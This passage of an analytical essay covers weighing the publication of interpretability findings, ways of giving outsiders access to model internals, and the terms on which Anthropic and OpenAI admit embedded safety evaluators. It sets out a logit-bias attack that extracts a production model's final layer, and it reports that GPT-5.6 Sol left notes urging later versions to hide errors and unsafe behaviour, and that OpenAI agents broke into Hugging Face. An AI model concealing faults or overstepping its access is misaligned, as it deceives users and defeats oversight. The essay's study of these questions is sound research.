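The hallucination result also shows why safety findings are hard to separate from capability findings. A model that makes up fewer facts is both safer to rely on and a better product. Nick Cammarata has suggested that some architectures make neurons easier to read. Using them could also improve both safety and capability, because a company that understands its model's neurons can fix the model's mistakes sooner.

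Mckernon and Shovelain propose some ways to tell safer research from riskier research. They think studying what an AI system values is safer than studying how it plans, because developers could use findings about its planning to improve it. They also consider explanations for humans much safer than explanations for AI systems, which might use them to improve themselves. This second distinction has become harder to maintain since 2023 because software agents now run many of the experiments on neurons and write the descriptions, and an agent with internet access can read papers written for people.

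### When disclosure helps defenders

Some findings could help people cause harm on purpose. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge whether publishing AI research would help attackers more than the people trying to stop them.

How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have learned the same thing without it, and whether they have the skill and resources to use it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

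Publishing a finding helps defenders most when they didn't already know about it, many people will start working on a solution, a solution exists, and that solution can spread easily.

Computer-security researchers usually publish the software flaws they find, after giving the vendor time to fix them. This tends to work because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. In 2019, OpenAI at first declined to release the largest versions of GPT-2, and people on both sides of the debate over the model borrowed their language from this practice.

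Shevlane and Dafoe think the disclosure of software flaws is a poor guide to publishing AI research, because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary human habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software update can't fix. Automatic detection might help, but it could require monitoring private calls, and attackers can train their systems to avoid a detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They don't consider the benefits of publication besides security, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether to publish.

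A company that uses a finding to build a more capable model isn't an attacker, but Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework can also cover people who cause harm through carelessness. For an idea about model design, the Goldilocks zone probably contains companies somewhat behind the leaders, because a student couldn't afford to try the idea on a large model, and a leading company with its own interpretability team might discover it independently.

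Shevlane and Dafoe note that publishing code mainly helps less capable users, because more capable ones can recreate the code from the paper. A researcher worried about rival AI companies therefore gains little by keeping the code private if they publish the idea.

### A rule for deciding

These considerations fit into a simple rule. Let B be the benefit of publishing a finding to everyone, and s the share of that benefit that would remain if only a trusted group had it. Let H be the harm if the wrong people learn the finding, and p the chance that they will learn it soon anyway. Publishing gives B − H, and closed sharing gives sB − pH. Publishing is better when:

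(1 − s)B > (1 − p)H

If the trusted group leaks the finding, or includes a company that will use it to build stronger models, p goes up and secrecy achieves less.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore the chance that another team will publish the same result, and should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible, because otherwise every team could use the others as an excuse to publish. They would also ignore how much of the result earlier papers have revealed. That seems too strict, because withholding a new paper doesn't withdraw the old ones.

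For a foundational result such as induction heads, B and H may both be large, and whether to publish depends heavily on guesses. Suppose B is 10, H is 20, and a trusted group could deliver 40 per cent of the benefit without publication. Publishing then adds 6 in benefit. If there is an 80 per cent chance that other developers would soon learn the result anyway, publishing adds only 4 in expected harm, so it is the better choice. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected harm rises to 10 and secrecy is better. For induction heads, the older recall test and the field's need for contributors both favoured publication. A finding that showed how to train the same model at a tenth of the cost would be a much better candidate for Soares's network, provided that its members didn't use it.

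A diagnostic tool, such as a probe for lies, should usually be published, because outsiders need it to check companies' claims and it improves as more people test it. The main danger is that a developer will train a model until the probe stops detecting lies, which might make the model honest or might only make its lies harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with Grover, a model that wrote fake news. After a detector had filtered its articles, the ones that remained were harder to detect. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method but keep some trained probes and test questions private for audits.

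A finding about one model usually carries little risk. If a researcher discovers that the exam board's model responds weakly to Spanish words for food, the vendor can fix it and nobody else can do much with the information. Mckernon and Shovelain cite a similar case, Nanda's detailed account of how one small network does modular arithmetic, but note that general techniques developed in such work could have unforeseen uses. Even a small benefit justifies publishing findings like these.

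Some findings are an exception to open publication because they can help people weaken a model's safeguards. For closed models, researchers can follow the practice used for software security flaws and tell the developer privately, wait for a fix and then publish. This works because the developer can update the model on its own servers. With an open-weight model, people will keep running old copies even after the developer releases a fix, so the details may have to stay private for much longer.

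## Giving access without giving the model away

Companies have reasons to keep a model's internals private even when nothing in them is dangerous. They want to protect trade secrets and their customers' privacy, and to prevent others from stealing the model or copying it through its outputs. These are good reasons not to hand over the weights, but several are much weaker when a researcher only wants to read activations. A company could often give her what she needs without giving her the model.

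### What the companies are protecting

Anyone who steals a copy of a model's weights can run the model, strip out its safety training and pass it on, and the company can never get the copy back. Nobody can run a model from a record of its activations. But the activations have to come from a machine that holds the weights, and Charnock and colleagues count weight theft among the risks of deeper access if the safeguards are poor.

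Trade secrets are harder to protect. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) note in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training method. A full set of activations would immediately reveal part of the architecture, because the length of each list of activations is the model's width and the number of lists shows how many layers it has. It would reveal much less about the training data and methods, which a rival would probably value more.

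Rivals can also copy a model by training another one to imitate its answers, which researchers call distillation. As Goyal and colleagues point out, ordinary API access is enough for this, so a company that sells such access already accepts the risk. Activations would probably help an imitator, since each token would come with thousands of numbers. But a researcher can train a probe with a few thousand prompts, and an imitator needs far more, so a limit on queries would stop imitators without much affecting researchers.

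The privacy argument depends on whose text the model is processing. Activations contain information about the text, so someone who recorded them during the exam board's test could learn what the candidates wrote. A researcher who types in her own questions about "carne" sees nobody else's data. The model might have memorised personal information in training, but people have extracted training data through ordinary APIs too.

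### What output scores reveal

A company can give away part of its model's design without showing anyone an activation. A token's logit is z · u, where z is the model's final internal state and u is the token's fixed list of weights. The number of entries in z is the model's width. Suppose a tiny model has a width of 2 and three tokens, whose lists are (0, 1) for Yes, (1, 1) for No and (1, 2) for Maybe.

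| Prompt | z (hidden from outsiders) | Yes | No | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | (4, 3) | 3 | 7 | 10 |

An outsider sees only the scores. The third row is the sum of the first two, and every further row she collects is also a sum of multiples of those two. Three scores could vary in three independent ways, but these vary in only two, so she knows the width is 2.

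The same thing happens at full size. If a model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, each prompt produces a list of 100,000 scores, but all the lists lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions. An outsider who collects a few more than 4,096 lists can estimate the width by counting how many are independent. Real scores contain rounding errors, so she looks for the point where the remaining variation drops sharply to almost nothing. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, they got 2,047.

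No commercial API they knew of returned every logit. Some returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and also let users set a "logit bias", an amount to add to a chosen token's score. This was enough. The attacker keeps the likeliest token, R, as a reference and adds a large bias, B, to four others so that they join it in the top five. For each boosted token i:

logit(i) − logit(R) = log P(i) − log P(R) − B

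Each query therefore reveals four scores relative to R. To find the width, the attacker needs scores for only slightly more than 4,096 of the 100,000 tokens. That takes about 4,096 × 4,096 / 4, or 4.2 million, very short queries.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues found the widths of two of its older production models, ada and babbage, for $1 and $2, and extracted the whole final layer of each for $4 and $12. Finding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 for one version and $800 for another. OpenAI confirmed the results and asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo widths.

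The attack recovers only one layer, up to an unknown linear transformation, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the layers below. Knowing a model's width gives rivals a clue to its total size, but Carlini and colleagues found no immediate practical consequences of knowing the layer. The attack is therefore better evidence that small design choices in an API can leak secrets than that a company must hide every score.

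### What providers have restricted since

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. The paper suggests several defences, including a ban on requesting log-probabilities and logit bias in the same query, because using both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. A company could also add noise to the scores or pad the final layer with fake dimensions. Padding made a version of GPT-2 with a width of 768 appear to have a width of 1,024.

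Log-probabilities have since become harder to get. In November 2026, OpenAI warned on its API documentation page *Create chat completion* that the available settings depend on the model, particularly for newer reasoning models. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates the loss of log-probabilities to o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Users in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quote an error message to the same effect, but they still got some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off.

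The forum threads don't show why OpenAI restricted log-probabilities, and the company may have had reasons unrelated to this attack. The restriction took away an easy way for outsiders to measure a model's confidence.

### When activations give away the weights

Unlimited access to activations could leak far more than the model's width. Much of a model's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of weights, and anyone who sees enough inputs and outputs of such a step can work out the matrix.

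Suppose one step turns (1, 0) into (3, 1) and (0, 1) into (2, 5). An observer who sees this knows all four weights, and can predict that (4, 7) will become 4 × (3, 1) + 7 × (2, 5), or (26, 39). For a matrix that takes 4,096 numbers as input, she needs 4,096 independent examples. Each token supplies one, so a long article might be enough, apart from rounding errors. Gradients can reveal just as much. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 result in which access to the gradients of a small two-layer network was enough to reproduce it almost exactly.

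So how well the weights are protected when researchers can read only activations depends on the limits on that reading. Fortunately, a probe usually needs activations from only one place in the model, rather than the input and output of every matrix. Sharing the outputs of two whole layers is also safer than sharing the input and output of a single matrix multiplication, because attention and other non-linear steps between the layers prevent simple algebra from recovering the weights.

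A company can also limit how much data leaves its servers. Suppose a closed model has a width of 16,000 and 400 billion two-byte weights, which take up 800 gigabytes. A researcher who wants one layer's activations at the last token of 3,000 replies needs 96 megabytes. With a limit of 100 megabytes a day, she could have her data on the first day, while someone exporting the whole model would need almost 22 years. The limit also works against clever attacks, because nobody can reconstruct 800 gigabytes of unpredictable numbers from 100 megabytes. However, the limit would have to cover all of a user's accounts together, and a thief might be satisfied with part of the model.

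### An interface that returns activations

The most direct arrangement is an API that accepts a prompt and returns activations from a layer the company has agreed to share. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager proposed "research APIs" for sufficiently trusted researchers working on relevant projects. Their list of core features included output scores, fine-tuning, stable versions, information about the model and access to families of related models. It left out activations, which interpretability research needs. They expected access to internals to become more important if interpretability methods matured.

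With an API that only returns activations, a researcher can train probes and compare how the model represents different prompts. She can't steer the model unless the API also lets her change the activations, and she can't draw an attribution graph without information about how features affect each other. She could in principle train a sparse autoencoder, but using a billion tokens from a layer 4,096 numbers wide would mean downloading about 8 terabytes, which would be slow and would exceed any sensible export limit.

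The company could reveal less by compressing the activations first. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained worked well on only 256 numbers per layer. If a company applied one fixed linear compression to every prompt, a researcher could study 256 dimensions of the activations without learning whether the full width was 4,096 or 16,000. She would lose whatever the compression discarded and have to trust the company not to discard something embarrassing.

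Giving access to a model's activations adds little computing cost, since the model calculates them anyway. Most of the expense would be in building the interface, checking applicants and watching for abuse.

### Sending the experiment to the model

A researcher can avoid downloading most of the activations by sending her experiment to the machine that runs the model. For example, she can describe the experiment using NNsight, a free programming library, and send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs it on a shared copy of an open-weight model.

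One reason to build remote-access systems was that many researchers lacked the hardware to run large models. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) looked at 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, although much better open models were available.

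Their example experiment changes three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and takes only a few lines of code:

1. The researcher downloads a description of the model's structure, without the weights, and writes the prompt "The truth is the".
2. She picks three neurons in layer 16, numbers 394, 5490 and 8929, and asks for each to have the value 10 at the last token. She also asks to save the model's output.
3. NNsight doesn't run these instructions yet. It records them as a graph that shows where each one connects to the model's normal computation.
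4. She adds the setting "remote=True", which sends the graph to NDIF as a small text file.
5. NDIF runs the prompt through a copy of the model that is already in memory. At layer 16 it replaces the three values, and the remaining layers continue from there.
6. NDIF returns the output she asked to save. Her computer picks the token with the highest score, and the model now says "lie" where it would have said "truth".

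On NDIF, a researcher's change to the model affects only her own run, so other people can use the same copy at the same time. Garçon, Anthropic's internal system for remote inspection, lets researchers run arbitrary code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider this unsafe on a shared model, so each user needs a separate copy. In their tests, sending an experiment to NDIF added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was slower than a local machine for small models, but it was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

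Remote execution supports almost every method in interpretability. Researchers can read and change activations, compute gradients and train small networks such as probes on the server. They can also have the server do the final calculation and return a single number, such as the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No".

### What NDIF hosts, and who pays

All of NDIF's models have public weights. NDIF's *Get Started* page lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models. In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also showed OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J, and the image generator FLUX.1 Schnell. Researchers can ask NDIF to load other models, including training checkpoints.

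Use is free, but the rules on who qualifies aren't entirely clear. The *Get Started* page calls all the models "open for public use", but NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts the publicly funded computers to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. Anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware, and people who don't write code can use NDIF through a browser tool called Workbench.

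American taxpayers cover most of the cost. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University to establish NDIF. The processors belong to an NSF-funded computing centre at the University of Illinois, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that NDIF also received resources from a national programme that gives researchers computing power. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, supported some of the people who built the system.

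### Could a company use the same system?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that NDIF gives no access to closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude. They say it is technically feasible for companies to adopt their approach while keeping the parameters secret, and they encourage companies to do so. The code is public, so a company could run the whole system on its own servers.

A company would have to modify NDIF's system before using it to give researchers access to a closed model. NDIF prevents users from altering the shared model but lets them work with a copy of its weights, which is harmless when anyone can download the originals. With a closed model, a user could ask the server to save the weights. Requiring every experiment to return a single number wouldn't solve this, because a user could request one weight at a time. The company would need to block direct access to the weights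 and limit the total amount of data each user can export.

The company would also have to decide who may change activations. Steering can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, so a user might get dangerous help without seeing the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern about evaluators who fine-tune models or test safety filters, since what these evaluators learn about bypassing safeguards would be useful to attackers. The company could reasonably let many people train probes but only a few steer.

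### Secure enclaves

Remote execution requires the researcher to trust the company, which sees her test questions and could run them on a different model or send back false activations. A secure enclave can reduce this problem. It is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read, and the hardware can confirm which program is running inside.

Suppose the exam board's auditor has a secret set of questions and the vendor has secret weights. They agree on a program that runs the questions, applies a probe and reports only the probe's accuracy. Each side loads its own secret into the program, so the vendor can't train its model on the questions and the auditor can't take the weights.

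An enclave can in principle run any method that can be written as a program. It suits planned tests better than exploration, because both parties have to approve each new program. It also doesn't make the results safe to release. If the approved program returns the raw activations entering and leaving a weight matrix, the auditor can calculate the weights from them.

Charnock and colleagues think enclaves could allow deeper access but must become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations. Existing enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing its weights. This would make it much harder to falsify activations undetected, but the proofs have similar practical problems.

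### Supervised work on company machines

The company can also invite the researcher in to work on its own machines. She could use any method there, including steering and attribution graphs, and try new ideas without negotiating a program for each one. She could also talk to the people who trained the model.

When an evaluator works under supervision, information can still leak, mainly through what she remembers. An evaluator who works with several companies might carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries, such as non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, and escorts. These take staff time, and the employees who know how to set them up may be busy. A dedicated liaison would help, but supervised work is still hard to offer to more than a few people.

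On-site access can also give the company control over the research. When three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face breach, they worked at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. A company worried about secrets will want some right to remove them, but it could use the same right to hide an embarrassing finding. Remote execution gives the company less control if the researcher can keep and publish whatever results the system lets her export.

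### An untested arrangement

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no white-box pilot on a closed model, and the later investigation at OpenAI's offices wasn't one either.

Garçon shows that remote inspection of closed models works for a company's own staff, and NDIF shows that many outsiders can share a model safely when its weights are public. Nobody has publicly shown that outsiders can safely run experiments remotely on a model whose weights must stay secret.

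In a small first trial, a company could offer access to one layer of an older model, accept only prompts that researchers write themselves, and cap how much data they export. This access would let a researcher train a truth probe on the exam board's marking model, but not steer the model.

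## Who grants access today

AI companies invite the outsiders who work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six embedded evaluators from the non-profit METR access close to that of its own staff. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose staff it calls embedded assessors.

Companies invite outside evaluators on very different terms. One evaluator might read a company's most sensitive test results but have no right to publish anything about them, while another might be free to publish but only allowed to chat with the model. What the public gains depends on who picks the evaluators, who can end their access, what they can publish, and what they can inspect, including whether they can see the model's internals. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and CNA reports that experts see this as a problem for the evaluators' independence.

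### METR at Anthropic

The METR team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos de IA* (2026). The team does not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

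The exception for architecture could restrict what METR learns about the model's internals. Because a full record of activations reveals part of the architecture, Anthropic would have to withhold the record, disguise it or relax the rule. Neither CNA nor Infobae mentions activations when describing what METR can see. The team might be able to run a probe through an internal tool without seeing the raw activations.

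Architecture can also matter for safety. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently redesigned its models so that they can think for longer before writing each token of their chain-of-thought. This may make their reasoning harder for people to follow. If Anthropic made a similar change, METR might notice that the written reasoning had become less informative but not learn why.

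METR has a stronger right to publish than to get access. It can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

When evaluators can complain about a company's redactions, the absence of a complaint is evidence that the redactions were proper. Suppose a company makes improper redactions in 20 of every 100 reports. If evaluators have to keep quiet about redactions, a reader who hears no complaint should still put the chance of an improper one at 20 per cent. If evaluators can complain, and do so in 18 of those 20 cases and in no others, only two of the 82 reports without complaints have improper redactions, or about 2 per cent. If fear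 of losing access leads them to complain in only half the bad cases, the share rises to 10 of 90, or about 11 per cent.

Neither CNA nor Infobae reports any terms on who can end the arrangement. Without a law or contract that guarantees access, Anthropic could presumably stop inviting METR, and METR could leave. Some evidence suggests that criticism alone won't end the relationship. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought a survey Anthropic relied on was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and question framing. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access later in the year.

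METR also has some protection from financial pressure. An evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it evaluates would find it harder to publish a bad review. METR says it accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies supply the access and tokens it needs to run their models. It raised about $71 million in other funding commitments over six months, according to its August funding update.

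### Anthropic's three tiers

Evaluators in the lowest tier of Anthropic's system carry out narrowly defined investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication rights and also gets employee-like access.

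SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

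It makes sense to check a report on biological weapons before publication, since a careless detail could help someone build one. But Anthropic's lowest tier doesn't meet the company's own standard for outside evaluation. According to Infobae, Anthropic holds that outside evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish their observations without prior restrictions. An organisation that needs approval to publish doesn't meet the last condition. Its work may be useful to Anthropic, but readers can't treat it as an independent evaluation by Anthropic's own standard.

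Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave, so they have much more power than METR to insist on an answer. But METR has more freedom to speak because it can publish, while bank examiners keep most of what they learn confidential.

### OpenAI before November

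METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR API access to the model, including a version without the usual safeguards, and access to the model's raw chain-of-thought. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says both sides informally understood that this review was for confidential material, and that METR made no changes it considered problematic. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight they could rely on.

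The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from another safety non-profit then had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. OpenAI could redact anything non-public. The company had first offered two days and then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

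More time would have helped, because the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. If an agent's summary of the logs suggested that the main model had a particular aim, the investigators couldn't query that model to check.

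The six days did produce a public report by people outside the company, which most security incidents don't get. No law required the investigation. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face breach didn't qualify.

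### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase of its embedded assessments. It said assessors would get access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. The newsletter writer Zvi quotes the terms of each agreement at length.

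| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use | What it can publish | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and code, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, subject to redactions whose effects it can describe | Four months |
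| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records for that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Not given |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved staff | Findings, but no results about internal-only models | Six weeks |
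| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, including signals recorded during training | Some findings as the work progresses | Not given |

Two of the assessors seem to have access to checkpoints but not white-box access. OpenAI says that METR can sample from checkpoints, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can query them. An assessor can then ask a model the same question at different stages of its training and see when a bad behavior began. This access is valuable and almost no outsiders have had it, but it doesn't include activations. Of the four agreements, only Goodfire's explicitly covers the analysis of internals.

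According to UA.News, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began to leave instructions for later versions of itself, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo will examine four claims about this kind of subversion: that training didn't reward it, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

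Six Apollo researchers will work on this for four months, about 500 working days in total, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. They also have better publication terms than METR had in June. If they found that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, their evidence might be a reward record that OpenAI considers confidential. OpenAI could remove that record from the report, but not merely because the finding was embarrassing, and Apollo could tell readers how much the removal weakened the public case.

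If Apollo heard about the same reward from an engineer, it couldn't publish what the engineer said unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can also withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

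These terms protect Apollo's conclusions fairly well once it has reached them, but they do less to ensure that it sees the right evidence. An assessor can tell readers about a redaction because she has seen the redacted text, but she can't report that a document was withheld if she doesn't know it exists.

METR's assessment is narrow in a different way, because it covers only one training run, which OpenAI chose. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches, including searches for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. The agreement came after a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system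 and found several new weaknesses, which METR reported in October.

### The September pledge

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. He was responding to a similar commitment by Anthropic. Many safety researchers think the November agreements break the promise.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None has access to OpenAI's Slack, where staff message each other about their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews are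 important because employees "help you find your blind spots".

Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, calls the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Zvi welcomes the agreements as a first step and thinks OpenAI picked good partners. But he adds that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves individual members of the assessors' teams.

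OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, calls the access "deep" and says it covers the tools and models that matter most for assessing important safety claims.

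Both descriptions can be accurate, because Ahmad is talking about depth and the critics are mostly talking about breadth. METR may see one training run in more detail than many OpenAI employees ever have, but an ordinary employee can stumble across a problem in a conversation about something else. Deep, narrow assessments work well for testing claims that OpenAI already knows are doubtful. They work poorly for finding problems that nobody thought to put in the agreement, and the Hugging Face breach was a surprise. The critics are right about the wording of the pledge, since few employees have to clear their conversations with colleagues in advance.

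OpenAI's arrangement has an advantage over Anthropic's because it involves four organisations with different specialities, and Transluce will examine the tests on which other safety claims depend. If METR overlooks something at Anthropic, nobody else currently has the access needed to notice it.

Companies also have reason to be cautious about how many systems they open to an evaluator, because anyone who stole her password could enter them too. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an API key for public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Still, it would be an attractive target if it had access to the internal messages of two competing companies.

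Employees also have to feel able to talk to outsiders. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety department. According to Understanding AI, Korbak said his superiors told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the only reason she received was that she had accessed an executive's email, which she said she did by accident and reported within minutes.

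OpenAI says that all three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right. An employee deciding how frankly to answer an assessor's question can't tell either, and may say less.

At least two of the pilots end on their own. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their six-week pilot with about eight more weeks in early 2027, with broader access. This plan puts pressure on Transluce, which could lose the second assessment if the first goes badly for OpenAI. A company could avoid this pressure by committing to the second assessment before it sees the results of the first.

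### Goodfire and the model's internals

Of the assessors, Goodfire does the work closest to interpretability research. It will send researchers to OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse model internals, monitor training runs, investigate unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. This may be the first arrangement announced by any company that gives outsiders white-box access to a closed model.

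IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report, summarises Goodfire's announcement of an AI safety partnership with OpenAI. Goodfire calls the work "model forensics" and hopes to help OpenAI's researchers catch problems that ordinary monitoring misses. For example, Goodfire might track a pattern of activations associated with deception through a training run. If the pattern became stronger while the model's answers stayed the same, tests of the answers alone would miss the change, but engineers who saw it could look at what the model had been learning from at that point.

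But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing its own researchers as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's results, which they will use to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the collaboration progresses, but this is a weaker commitment than Apollo's, which specifies two reports, their subjects and what Apollo can say about redactions. Goodfire could keep its promise by publishing a paper about a new method and nothing about whether any particular model is safe.

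Zvi remarks that this looks a lot like contract work, and OpenAI's own definition supports his view. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about safety or add evidence about them. Apollo's work fits that definition because it has four claims to test, while Goodfire has a list of things to help with. A team that helps to fix a model during training is partly responsible for how it turns out, so if it later found a serious flaw, it might be reporting on its own failure.

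Goodfire's commercial position makes its independence harder to judge. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, over four times the $1.25 billion valuation Goodfire had announced in February. IT之家 relays that the talks took place over the summer, while OpenAI was investigating its incidents, and that Altman took part. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company would be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Anthropic also owns a small stake in Goodfire, from a $1 million investment in 2025.

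Turning down that much money is evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but this seems to mean the freedom to have many customers, and a company with many customers can still be reluctant to embarrass any of them. METR accepts no payment, so it is in a better position to publish bad news about a model, but it doesn't appear to have access to the model's internals.

Goodfire's findings may still spread without becoming public. If it finds a good way to monitor training at OpenAI, it could build the method into a product and sell it to other developers, within whatever limits OpenAI sets. This might make those developers' models safer. A university researcher would benefit only if Goodfire published the method, and even then she couldn't check how well it had worked on OpenAI's models.

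OpenAI could get much more public value from the arrangement by connecting it to Apollo's assessment, which OpenAI has announced as a separate project with a different purpose. One of Apollo's claims is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion. That claim is partly about the model's internals, since a model might reason in ways that its chain-of-thought doesn't show. If Apollo could choose some of the questions that Goodfire's tools are used to investigate, and report the results on its own publication terms, readers would get evidence about the model's internals from an organization whose job is to test OpenAI's claims.

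### Promises and legal duties in the United States

OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026. In the accord, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, so an outsider can't use it to demand access. An assessment of safety controls also doesn't have to include access to a model's internals. An assessor could check who has permission to start a training run, and whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts, without seeing any activations.

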